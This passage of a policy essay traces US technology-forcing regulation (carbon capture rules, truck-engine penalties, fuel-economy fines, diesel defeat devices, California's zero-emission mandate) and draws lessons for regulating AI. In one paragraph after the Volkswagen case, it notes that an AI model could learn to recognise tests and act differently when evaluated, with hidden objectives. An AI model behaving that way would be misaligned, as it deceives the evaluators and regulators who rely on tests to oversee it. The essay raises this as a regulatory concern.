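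Courts have not confined this second phrase to equipment in routine use. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (Wald, 1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on sulphur dioxide and particulates from new coal plants, which environmental groups considered too lax and electricity companies too strict. The court allowed the EPA to count on improvements in design if it had substantial evidence that they were feasible, but the agency still needed a demonstrated system to improve on. A standard based on the trap-oxidizer of 1980, which had lasted a quarter of the required distance, would have been much harder to defend under this wording.

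The EPA tested the phrase with carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust so that the operator can store it underground. EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024) announced limits requiring coal plants staying open for the long term and new gas plants that run most of the time to control 90 per cent of their carbon emissions by 2032. The agency called the necessary technologies "available and cost-effective", as quoted by Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme. It did not present the limits as technology forcing.

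Opponents disputed this. The Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing for a group of states, argued that carbon capture cost too much and that nobody had adequately demonstrated it. The environmental groups CATF and NRDC (2025) replied that 90 per cent capture already met the legal test and that the EPA, by then under President Trump, was inventing a stricter one to repeal the rule. Much of the argument was about Boundary Dam, a coal unit in Saskatchewan that has captured carbon since 2014. Its equipment was designed to capture 90 per cent but has captured considerably less over long periods.

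No court settled the question. The Supreme Court declined to block the rule in October 2024, and the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold in 2025 while the new administration reconsidered the rule. According to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, the agency's administrator signed a partial repeal on 14 September 2026. It removed the limits for existing coal plants and the capture requirement for new gas plants. The EPA now found that 90 per cent capture "has not been adequately demonstrated" (quoted in Menton, 2026, *Rescission Of Carbon Emissions Standards For Power Plants*) and that the cost was unreasonable.

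NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA's Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* asks why the EPA did not consider 80 or 75 per cent if 90 was too high. NHTSA lost *State Farm* on a similar argument, having scrapped a rule without discussing the obvious alternative. Health and environmental groups sued within days of the repeal, and states and cities followed on 1 October. *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the merits by 3 November and that the repeal would take effect on 16 November.

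The EPA has also tried to remove the legal basis for such rules. EPA (2025) proposed to find that greenhouse gases from power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would make the state of carbon capture technology irrelevant. The agency renewed that effort in a separate proposal on the day it signed the partial repeal. It had already withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public. An agency can therefore end a technology-forcing rule by changing its view of either the technology or the danger. The 2024 rule lasted just over two years, and no plant had to meet its capture deadline.

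### *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*

Two recent Supreme Court decisions changed how agencies can claim the power to write such rules. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a 2015 plan that set limits for existing power plants on the assumption that companies would shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance, and that section 111 did not provide it. The Court did not forbid limits based on equipment at an individual plant, which left carbon capture as one of the few ways to require deep emissions cuts. This helps explain why the 2024 rule depended heavily on it.

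*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts now decide for themselves what a word such as "available" or "feasible" means. They still review an agency's factual findings and forecasts more leniently, if the agency explains them.

Neither decision overturned the earlier rulings on forecasting, and those rulings fit the new approach fairly well. In 1981, three years before *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit agreed with General Motors about which section of the Act covered diesel cars but deferred to the EPA on when the trap-oxidizer would be ready. The court in *International Harvester* also rejected the agency's definition of a light vehicle, which included small trucks.

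The effect on AI regulation would probably be greater, because an agency could not safely rely on a broad older statute about unfair business practices or commerce to require proof of safety. Congress would have to grant that power clearly. If it wanted to force new methods, it would also have to choose words closer to "will be available" than to "adequately demonstrated". Alternatively, Congress could write the requirement into the statute, as it did in 1970.

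### What the agency's record must contain

The exact requirements depend on the statute, and no single case imposed all of these. An agency that wanted its rule to survive in late 2026 would need to include:

1. **Authority.** Statutory wording that lets it require technology not yet in use, and that is explicit if the rule would reshape a major industry.
2. **Harm.** Evidence of the danger, even if scientists cannot name a safe level. In a 1980 case on benzene, the Supreme Court threw out an OSHA limit because the agency had not first found a significant risk.
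3. **A test.** A way to measure compliance that gives the same result when repeated, at least where the statute requires objective standards, as in *Chrysler*.
4. **The present state of the technology.** The best results so far, how far they fall short, and an explanation of any data that point the other way.
5. **The path to compliance.** The major steps that remain, plausible reasons why firms can complete each in time, and answers to theoretical objections.
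6. **The forecasting method.** The assumptions and likely error behind any calculation, published early enough for companies to challenge them.
7. **Lead time.** Separate allowances for development and production, with a review early enough to relax the limit before the best-prepared firm commits its money.
8. **Cost and supply.** Evidence that the industry as a whole can bear the cost and keep meeting basic demand, even if some firms or products disappear.
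9. **Alternatives.** Reasons for rejecting obvious weaker or stricter options, and for any change from the agency's earlier position.

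## Since 1977: deadline relief, penalties, credit trading and cheating

A technology-forcing rule can survive every court challenge and still fail if companies expect the government to relax it. The judges in *International Harvester* doubted that the EPA would ever enforce the 1970 Act by stopping the sale of most new American cars. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, note that the agency never used this power and cite evidence that nobody intended it to. They describe a similar pattern with the states, which the Act threatens with the loss of federal highway money and a bar on new factories if their air stays too dirty. The EPA has been reluctant to impose the harshest of these sanctions but willing to impose milder ones.

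### Why a threat to close an industry is weak

A company is deciding whether to spend R on research. The research has a probability q of producing a compliant product, and the government has a probability p of relaxing the rule before enforcing it. If the government enforces the rule and the company has no compliant product to sell, the company loses L.

- Without research, the company's expected loss is (1 − p)L.
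- With research, it pays R, and its expected loss falls to (1 − q)(1 − p)L.

The research therefore saves the company q(1 − p)L on average, and the company invests only if

R < q(1 − p)L

Suppose, with invented figures, that the research costs $300 million, the loss would be $2 billion, and the research has an even chance of working. The company invests if $300 million is less than 0.5 × (1 − p) × $2 billion, which means p, the chance that the government backs down, must be below 0.70. So the company would do the research even if it thought the government would probably back down. That threshold falls quickly as the research becomes less likely to work.

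| Chance that the research succeeds (q) | The company invests if the chance of relaxation (p) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | It never invests |

In the last row, the company would not invest even if enforcement were certain. This is a problem for a demand like Russell's, because a developer might reasonably estimate q to be very low, and a firmer deadline would then do little. Public money for early research might do more, because it could raise q or cut the company's share of R.

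The same figures help explain why companies lobby. For a company that has done no research, raising the chance of relaxation by 0.1 is worth $200 million (0.1 × $2 billion).

The model treats p as fixed, but p depends on what the whole industry does. If every company fails, the government will almost certainly relent, whereas if several succeed, it can enforce the rule and buyers will still have cars to choose from. Each company therefore has to guess what its rivals will do, and if all of them expect the others to hold back, holding back is fairly safe. That is why Honda's engine and General Motors' 1974 testimony hurt the other carmakers' case for delay. The model also leaves out any income from selling or licensing the invention, and the loss to a company that prepares for a rule the government then drops. In the model, a company without a compliant product can't sell anything, but in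 practice it could cheat and sell a noncompliant one.

### Phase-ins, reviews and suspensions

Regulators can make enforcement more believable by first applying a limit to only part of the industry's output. In 2001 the EPA ordered a 95 per cent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy truck engines, to 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour. No technology could achieve this at the time, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The limit applied to half of each manufacturer's new diesel engines from 2007 and to all of them from 2010. A manufacturer could therefore try a new system on some engines first, and the agency could refuse to certify one engine without stopping the sale of every truck.

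Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, in which a liquid injected into the exhaust helps turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. By 2010 all but one of the major manufacturers had engines that met the limit. This was a better result than the 1970 Act achieved, but engineers were adapting to trucks a method whose chemistry power stations had used for decades. They also had nine years, compared with about four for the first catalytic converters.

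An agency can also announce when it will reconsider a limit. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, argue that regular, predictable revision makes a policy last longer, because companies know the rules will change only after public debate and plenty of warning. They think it also protects a rule from a hostile new government.

Experience since 2012 gives some reason to doubt this. That year the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for cars up to the 2025 model year and promised to decide by April 2018 whether the limits for later years were still appropriate. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the agency decided to keep them. In April 2018, under President Trump, it reversed that decision, and in 2020 it weakened the limits. The review date gave companies warning, as intended, but also gave opponents an official occasion to attack the limits.

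Suspensions under the 1970 Act relieved the whole industry. For carbon monoxide in 1981 and 1982, Congress instead let the EPA grant waivers for particular models, so the limit still applied to other cars. But a company pays nothing for even a narrow waiver, and a rival that has already paid for better equipment gets no compensation.

### Averaging, banking and trading

Credit trading deals with that unfairness by paying the company that does better than the limit. For truck engines, the calculation is roughly

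credits = (limit − certified emissions) × work done over the engine's life × engines sold

Suppose one company sells 50,000 engines that emit 0.10 grams, half the limit of 0.20, and another sells 25,000 engines that emit 0.40 grams. If every engine does the same amount of work, the first company earns 0.10 × 50,000 = 5,000 units of credit, and the second needs 0.20 × 25,000 = 5,000. Total emissions are the same as if every engine had exactly met the limit.

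A manufacturer can use credits from engines that are cleaner than the standard to offset its engines that don't meet it, which is called averaging. It can also save the credits for a later year (banking) or sell them to another manufacturer (trading). A company that lags will buy credits as long as they cost less than cleaning up its own engines, so a company that is ahead earns money by selling them. The later market in ZEV credits works on the same principle.

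Credit trading requires a common unit, such as a gram of nitrogen oxides, which does much the same damage whichever truck emits it, at least within a region. Trading would be hard to use for safety assurance because evidence that one AI model is safe does not make up for a lack of evidence about another.

Banking also lets a company delay compliance, as the American truck manufacturer Navistar did. Instead of using selective catalytic reduction, it chose to improve exhaust gas recirculation, which carmakers had used in the 1970s. Its engines still exceeded the emissions limit in 2010, so it used banked credits to keep selling them. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the company was betting that its technology would work before the credits ran out.

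Letting a company make that bet has some merit. Short deadlines may have narrowed the search for solutions in the 1970s, whereas Navistar's credits gave it about two more years to try an alternative. But in October 2011 Navistar told the EPA that its credits would run out during 2012, and it still had no compliant engine. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that without further relief, Navistar expected to stop making its heaviest class of engines and trucks for the domestic market.

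### Nonconformance penalties and the Navistar dispute

Congress had provided for this situation in 1977. Section 206(g) of the Clean Air Act lets a manufacturer sell an engine that misses the standard if it pays a nonconformance penalty on each one. The penalty has to rise with the amount of excess pollution, go up periodically, and remove any competitive disadvantage for manufacturers that comply. In simplified form:

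penalty per engine = (emissions − limit) × rate × periodic increase

The EPA bases the penalty rate on the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $3,000 an engine and the penalty is $2,000, a company that fails to meet the standard is $1,000 better off on each sale than one that meets it. Companies cannot pay to exceed an upper limit on emissions, which is normally the previous standard.

Under its 1985 rules, the agency can offer the penalty only if the new standard is harder to meet than the old one, "substantial work will be required" to meet it, and at least one manufacturer is likely to lag behind for technological reasons.

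A penalty can be a stronger incentive than the threat of a more costly shutdown if the company thinks the government is more likely to enforce it. The company in the earlier example has a $300 million research project with an even chance of success. If it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the government will back down from a $2 billion shutdown, the research is worth 0.5 × 0.15 × $2 billion, or $150 million, so the company does nothing. If the government instead charges $3,000 on each of the 400,000 engines the company expects to sell, the penalty totals $1.2 billion. Officials can collect that without closing a factory, so the company puts the chance of a reprieve at only 20 per cent. The research is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $1.2 billion, or $480 million, and the company goes ahead.

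The Navistar case shows how hard it is to set up such a penalty late. On 31 January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams, two and a half times the limit, if they paid a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Any manufacturer could use the rule, but only Navistar needed it. The EPA thought Navistar might have only three or four months of credits left, so it skipped the usual public comment.

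Navistar's competitors, which had paid for technology that worked, sued over both the size of the penalty and the EPA's decision to offer one at all. In June the D.C. Circuit struck down the interim rule because the EPA had no good reason to skip public comment. The agency had cited the harm to Navistar and its employees, customers and suppliers. The court replied that any manufacturer with a product that missed a standard could make the same claim, and quoted the competitors' complaint that the rule existed only "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices".

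The EPA tried again in September 2012, this time after public comment and with higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) noted in a related ruling. The court struck down this version too in December 2013. The test in the 1985 rules was whether substantial work "will be" required, but by 2012 most of the industry had already done the work. The EPA had rewritten the test to count past work without telling the public it was considering the change. It had never before offered a penalty after a standard had taken full effect.

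Neither ruling settled whether Navistar deserved relief or what a fair price would have been. They also came too late to matter much to the company. In July 2012, a month after the first ruling, Navistar announced that it was switching to its competitors' technology, according to FleetOwner. The shrinking supply of credits had probably made the switch necessary anyway.

The episode suggests that the credibility problem can arise even when only one company fails to comply. Several manufacturers were selling compliant engines, so the country would still have had new trucks if the EPA had refused to help, but the agency hurried to save one company anyway. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure over a single large developer, especially one with many business customers. It would do better to set the penalty and its conditions when it wrote the rule, before anyone knew which company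 would need them.

Penalties also suit some harms better than others. A truck that emits 0.30 grams instead of 0.20 does a little more damage, and a fee can reflect that. If the harm is catastrophic, a fee does little for the people harmed, and the upper limit is the important part of the rule.

### Fuel-economy fines fall to zero

A 1975 law requires each carmaker's new vehicles to reach an average fuel economy. NHTSA, which runs the programme, calculated the fine for a shortfall as follows:

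fine = tenths of a mile per gallon below the standard × rate × vehicles sold

The penalty for 2019 cars was $14 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. A company whose cars averaged 2 miles per gallon below it would have owed 20 × $14, or $280, per car.

Some companies paid the fines instead of building more efficient vehicles. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains that they could afford to because they made large profits on inefficient ones. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024 for missing the 2019 and 2020 standards, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Other companies bought credits, often from makers of electric cars.

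On 4 July 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that set the maximum fine to $0.00. *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a note by the law firm Sidley, points out that the standards stayed in law. NHTSA then told carmakers that they would owe no fines for any model year from 2022 onward. In the investment model, this reduces L to zero as far as fines are concerned, so no level of q or p makes research worthwhile.

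It also removed most of the reason to buy fuel-economy credits, since a carmaker gains nothing by paying more for a credit than the fine it would otherwise owe. A company that had already bought credits for the 2022 models had spent money that a less careful rival had kept.

The financial effects were soon visible:

- **Buyers of credits.** General Motors had spent $3.5 billion since 2022 on credits for fuel-economy and exhaust rules, according to The Star's *Emissions rollback to gift Detroit carmakers billions* (2025). Ford cut its commitments to buy credits by nearly $1.5 billion in 2025 and planned to put the money into petrol models and hybrids.
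- **Sellers of credits.** CBT News reported that Rivian, a maker of electric trucks and cars, could not complete credit sales it had already negotiated, and that Tesla had lowered its expected credit revenue by $1.1 billion.
- **Products.** Carmakers could now build as many large pickups as they could sell, as Michigan Public (2025) put it. General Motors reduced its plans for electric vehicles at two factories and converted a third to petrol pickups.

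Tesla earned $2.76 billion from credits in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), an average of $690 million a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating income was 56 per cent lower than a year before. The company named lower credit revenue as one cause, along with higher spending on AI and research (Xinhua, *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct*, 2026). *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) gives that quarter's gross margin on cars as 18.5 per cent with credits and 18.1 per cent without. On car revenue of $20.56 billion, that implies credit sales of very roughly $100 million.

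The zero fine is only part of the explanation. The $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended on 30 September 2025, and the government was also dismantling federal and Californian exhaust rules. Notebookcheck also describes the removal of a multiplier that had raised a Tesla Model Y's rating from about 135 miles per gallon to close to 900. Without it, Tesla earns fewer credits for each car, whatever a credit is worth. Carmakers argued that the old standards had required them to sell more plug-in cars than people wanted, so some of the move back to petrol may reflect demand.

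In September 2026 NHTSA lowered the standards too. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) covers the 2022 to 2031 model years, and its stated aims include removing "distortions" that had led companies to design cars the market did not want. NHTSA expects new vehicles to average 34.9 miles per gallon by 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards*. Experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* called the new standards "seemingly inconsequential", because automakers face no fine for missing them.

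A fixed fine is easier to enforce than a shutdown, but Congress can remove it just as it postponed the exhaust deadlines. Carlson and Burtraw hoped that flexible rules would outlast the politicians who wrote them. Credit trading gave some companies, above all Tesla, a stake in this rule, but they could not save it.

### Defeat devices

A company that cannot meet a standard, and does not want to pay or wait, may build a product that passes the test without meeting the standard. It will be tempted to cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty is less than the cost of complying. With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a $2 billion penalty, the expected cost of cheating is $200 million, less than the $300 million cost of the research project.

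The first large case involved most of the companies that made heavy diesel engines in the United States. To certify an engine, a manufacturer tested it in a laboratory on a short cycle that mainly imitated city driving. By the 1990s, a computer controlled when the engine injected its fuel. Injecting it earlier saves fuel but makes combustion hotter, which produces more nitrogen oxides. The companies' software kept emissions low under test conditions and switched to the fuel-saving setting on long motorway runs, when emissions could reach about three times the limit. Investigators could find this only by measuring engines at a steady cruising speed, which the official cycle hardly covered.

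In 1998 seven manufacturers settled with the government without admitting they had broken the law. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties and agreed to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002. The whole settlement cost about $1 billion.

Critics replied that the engines had passed the only test the EPA had written. Morriss and colleagues also object that the agency used a lawsuit to impose new standards without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires. Caterpillar, one of the seven companies, helped to fund their work. The complaint about the test is partly fair, since the EPA could have included more motorway driving. But its regulations also banned devices that weakened emission controls in normal use, and long motorway runs are normal use for a heavy truck.

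The settlement led to better ways of detecting cheating. It required the companies to support on-road emissions testing, and engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment to measure a truck's exhaust as it drove.

Engineers at the same university later uncovered Volkswagen's fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid them to test three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected to show Europeans how clean diesels could be under strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars passed California regulators' laboratory tests.

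In the official test, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and compared the car's speed and running time with the official pattern. It ran the emission controls fully if they matched, and cut the controls back on the road.

Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested them again and found emissions still far too high. The company did not admit cheating until September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. The cheating software was in nearly half a million American cars and about 11 million worldwide, some sold as early as the 2009 model year.

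When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its engineers could not design a diesel that met the American limit and would also attract enough customers. Technology-forcing rules are meant to make companies solve this kind of problem, but because the test was predictable, deceiving the regulators was cheaper. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine on top of a civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, but for years its engineers could reasonably have thought that nobody would check for cheating.

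Road testing exposed Volkswagen because investigators could measure the same gas outside the laboratory and compare it with the same limit. Without a similar measurement for hidden objectives, watching an AI model in ordinary use might not reveal that it had behaved differently in a test. The legal remedy also fits AI less well, because a model could learn to recognise a test during training without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas someone at Volkswagen wrote the code that recognised the emissions test.

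## 1990 to 2003: California requires zero-emission cars and retreats

An electric car has no exhaust, so it cannot be built to cheat an exhaust test, and it does not pollute more as it ages. Ageing mattered to the California Air Resources Board, the state agency that regulates vehicle emissions, because its engineers had found that petrol cars polluted considerably more as they got older. In September 1990 the Board ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to make 2 per cent of their new cars and light trucks zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs) from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003, but in 2003 it did not require any.

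### How a prototype led to a quota

*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from hearing records and about 50 interviews. Sperling joined the Board in 2007. Los Angeles exceeded the federal ozone limit on 176 days in 1988, and California risked losing federal road funding. Officials and carmakers both believed that petrol cars could not become dramatically cleaner. Even so, the first drafts of the Board's new emissions programme did not require electric cars, because its staff thought the available batteries cost too much and ran down too soon.

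In January 1990 General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 mph in 8 seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. He also acknowledged that owners would have to replace the batteries about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500, and that GM was about two-thirds of the way to a marketable car. Many officials and campaigners nevertheless remembered the speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996.

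Don Drachand, who ran the Board's vehicle emissions division, already thought California would eventually need cars with no emissions. Driving the Impact gave him and his staff the confidence to propose requiring them. State law did not let them prescribe a technology, so they wrote the rule to allow any vehicle with zero emissions and pointed to the Impact as evidence that one was feasible. The rule was formally a performance standard, but they expected only battery cars to meet it at first.

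The staff also wanted at least one large carmaker not to call the rule impossible. Ford agreed not to oppose it openly if companies got enough lead time and a gradual phase-in. The staff thought a 2 per cent share of sales was feasible for 1998, and hoped that once the share reached 10 per cent, electric cars would sell without further help from regulators. GM had expected the Impact to make up about 0.5 per cent of its sales.

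Other opposition was mild because the quota was a small part of a large programme. Carmakers were busy with earlier limits on petrol cars, and oil companies were busy with a plan to make them sell methanol. People in the car industry called the quota "a footnote". GM's managers expected to negotiate the percentages down at the reviews the Board had promised every two years. Carmakers could also trade credits, or pay $5,000 for each car they failed to supply.

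GM had shown its rivals and its regulator a promising prototype, and the regulator responded with a quota four times GM's own sales forecast. California's old two-device rule had similarly discouraged openness. An AI developer that publicised an early method of safety assurance might worry that its regulator would respond the same way.

### The catalytic converter as a precedent

The Board's officials reasoned that carmakers had called the exhaust limits impossible and then met them with catalytic converters, so a mandate should work for electric cars too. Collantes and Sperling think the officials underestimated how much electric cars differed from catalytic converters in cost, technical difficulty and customer acceptance.

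The largest difference between the exhaust limits and the ZEV quota was probably that the quota depended on customers' choices. The exhaust limits applied to every new car, so buyers could not choose a cheaper one that didn't meet them. Under the ZEV quota, petrol cars stayed on sale beside the electric ones, so carmakers had to find buyers who preferred electric cars or pay people to take them. One industry interviewee complained that the Board was "mandating the way the customers would have to behave."

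The California Air Resources Board did little to find out whether people would buy electric cars, and its staff had no market study. The staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500 more at most, and that savings on maintenance would roughly pay for replacement batteries. They had consulted AeroVironment, an engineering firm that had helped GM develop the Impact.

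Andrew Wortman, a Board member with an industry background, challenged these figures at the hearing. He estimated that the owner would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new lead-acid batteries every 15 months. He proposed deleting the quota, but no other member seconded the motion. The staff knew that lead-acid batteries were inadequate, but they were counting on the electronics industry and the mandate itself to drive enormous improvements in other types.

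### What the battery panels found

The Board later asked outside experts to check that forecast. The first panel reported in December 1995 that advanced batteries were unlikely to be ready in the quantities or at the costs that the early quotas required. It said that even if everything went well, companies could not expect them before 2000 or 2001.

The second panel visited the leading battery developers and carmakers. It judged nickel-metal hydride batteries the most advanced type that companies could realistically mass-produce by 2003 (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*). The table compares them with the targets that a consortium of American carmakers had set for electric cars to begin entering the market, except for the whole-pack target, which the panel set itself.

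| | Target | Nickel-metal hydride in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored per kilogram | 150 watt-hours | 65 to 70 watt-hours |
| Life | 10 years, 1,000 deep charging cycles | Probably 10 years and 100,000 miles |
| Cost per kilowatt-hour | $150 at 25,000 packs a year | At least $300 at 20,000 packs a year |
| Cost of a whole pack | About $3,500 to $4,000 | $9,500 to $13,000 at 10,000 to 20,000 packs a year |

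The panel worked out what a pack could cost by assuming that the rest of a mass-produced electric car would cost the same as a petrol car. The battery then had to pay for itself through cheaper energy:

saving per mile = (petrol price ÷ miles per gallon) − (electricity price ÷ miles per kilowatt-hour)

With petrol at $1.33 a gallon, a car that got 24 miles to the gallon cost about 5.5 cents a mile to fuel. An electric car that got 2.5 miles to the kilowatt-hour cost 2 cents a mile with electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The saving of 3.5 cents a mile comes to about $4,200 over 120,000 miles, and somewhat less after discounting the later years. Petrol would have had to double in price to raise the saving very substantially.

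The batteries had become durable enough, but they cost two to three times too much. Making more than 100,000 packs a year would lower the cost only to between $7,000 and $9,000 a pack. A typical family-sized electric car would still go only 75 to 100 miles on a charge, and a bigger battery would make it heavier and more expensive. Lithium-ion batteries stored more energy, but they lasted only two to four years and would cost even more at first.

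By then the California Air Resources Board had abandoned its early estimate. In the *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the California Zero-Emission Vehicle* regulations, written for a January 2001 hearing, its staff put the extra cost of an electric car in 2003 at $7,500 for a small city model and more than $20,000 for a motorway-capable model with nickel batteries.

### The Board gives way, 1996 to 2003

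The Board made its first large concession in 1996, after the first panel's report, when it repealed the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 per cent quota for 2003. In return, the seven carmakers signed agreements to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads between 1998 and 2000. According to *Air Pollution Regulation in California and the Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Ketchum, 2002), the carmakers also agreed to continue their research and to make up for the lost pollution cuts in other ways, such as a national programme of cleaner cars.

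In 1998 the Board began to accept very clean petrol cars as partial substitutes. To qualify, a car had to meet the state's strictest exhaust limit, let no fuel vapour escape, and carry an emissions warranty for 15 years or 150,000 miles. Each one earned at least a fifth of a credit. Large carmakers could cover 6 of the 10 percentage points this way. At a fifth of a credit each, that meant building 30 such cars for every 100 they sold. The other 4 points had to come from true ZEVs.

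In September 2000 the Board voted unanimously to keep the mandate, but four months later it cut the requirement again. Hybrids could cover half of the remaining 4 percentage points. The revision was stricter in the long run, because the total would rise to 16 per cent by 2018 and the Board would start counting larger vehicles such as minivans. Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001) reported that carmakers would also have to supply 100,000 other very clean vehicles in 2003.

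The 2001 revision gave extra credits for electric cars that companies supplied early. Some companies earned them with "neighbourhood" vehicles, which had a top speed of 25 mph. DaimlerChrysler's cost only $6,000 to $7,000 to build, according to Ketchum. The California Air Resources Board acknowledged in a 2003 paper that the early credits had reduced the number of true zero-emission vehicles companies needed to build from 2003 on. Some companies had saved enough credits to put off building any more for several years.

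General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and a group of Fresno car dealers sued in January 2002 over the 2001 revision's credits for hybrids. The hybrid option was meant to make the mandate easier to meet, but some of the credits depended on how much fuel the hybrids saved. The plaintiffs argued that this amounted to regulating fuel economy, which only the federal government may do. The Board replied that no company had to build hybrids. The judge thought the other ways of complying cost so much more that companies had no real choice, and on 11 June 2002 issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the whole revision for 2003 and 2004 models.

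The California Air Resources Board's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004) reports that in April 2003 the Board removed every reference to fuel economy and postponed the start to the 2005 model year. Large carmakers could either follow percentages like those of 2001, or together build about 250 hydrogen fuel cell cars by the 2008 model year and meet the rest of the quota with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

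| Date of rule | True ZEVs required in 2003 | Approximate number of cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 per cent of sales | 100,000 |
| 1998 | At least 4 per cent | 22,000 |
| January 2001 | At least 2 per cent | 4,650 to 15,450 |
| April 2003 | None until 2005 | 0 |

The range for 2001 depends on which type of electric car companies built. If they used hybrids as much as the rule allowed, they would need 4,650 ordinary electric cars or 15,450 neighbourhood electric cars, which earned less credit.

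The fuel-cell option was less of a retreat in technology than in the number of cars required. The Board conceded that fuel-cell cars cost far more than battery cars and were "clearly not ready for volume production". But carmakers wanted to develop them and saw no profit in battery cars. The Board's staff proposed setting no numbers beyond 2008 until experts had reviewed the technology. Many people objected that companies would then do little research and tell the reviewers that nothing had changed. The Board agreed and set the numbers at 2,500 fuel-cell cars for 2009 to 2011, 25,000 for 2012 to 2014 and 50,000 for 2015 to 2017.

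Rivalry between carmakers had helped regulators in the 1970s. In *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, Collantes (2005) models a regulator facing several carmakers and concludes that competition tends to prevent them from colluding, which the regulator can use to its advantage. But the regulator can use competition this way only if some company has a product ready to sell. In 2003 no carmaker had an affordable electric car, so none stood to gain much from a strict rule.

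### The EV1 and the dispute over demand

General Motors turned the Impact into the EV1 and leased it to the public. Its light, streamlined body gave it an unusually long range. With nickel batteries that made up nearly 40 per cent of its weight, it could travel almost 150 miles.

Most carmakers stopped building electric cars once they had met the 1996 agreements. In September 2000 about 2,300 were on California's roads, according to the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. Former EV1 drivers told the Board's workshops that GM had recalled their cars and that they could not get another electric car. By late 2002 only three full-sized electric models were still available, according to Ketchum, and the EV1 was not among them. Other drivers complained that companies would not extend their three-year leases, so in 2003 the Board offered extra credits for lease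 extensions.

Carmakers blamed weak demand. For most of the EV1's first two years GM had about 200 days' supply in stock, compared with the usual 60, and Honda leased only 122 of its electric cars between 1997 and 1999. Two studies of demand reached conclusions that suited their sponsors. One, for Toyota and GM, concluded that the average buyer would not accept an electric version of Toyota's RAV4 even for free. The other, for a group that promoted electric transport, found that electric cars could win 12 to 18 per cent of California's market.

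Supporters of the mandate thought the companies had not really tried. None offered a five-seat, four-door saloon, the most popular kind of car. Most electric cars available to the public could only be leased, with limits on mileage, although 40 per cent of the people who wanted to buy one said they would not lease. A survey in northern and central California found that only 7 per cent of likely customers knew of even one electric model. The Board's staff accepted that the companies had made "good-faith efforts" to meet the 1996 agreements, but those agreements covered fewer than 2,000 cars.

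Cost explains more than either of these. The electric RAV4 cost $42,500, while the petrol one started at $17,035. Customers quickly took up Ford's electric pickup when it leased for $214 a month, close to the $200 for the petrol version, but a carmaker charging that little would lose money on every vehicle. Better marketing might have found more customers, but the independent battery panel's figures suggest it would also have increased the losses.

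### What the mandate produced instead

The clearest success was a cleaner petrol car. In 2000 only one model, a Nissan Sentra, met the conditions for partial credit under the mandate. By the 2003 model year carmakers were marketing an estimated 140,000 cars that did. Much of this change was due to the mandate, which rewarded a combination of low emissions and long warranties that few buyers would have asked for. The new cars also weakened one of the original reasons for the mandate, which was that petrol cars could not become dramatically cleaner. The Board still doubted that California could meet its air quality standards without ZEVs, because people drove so much.

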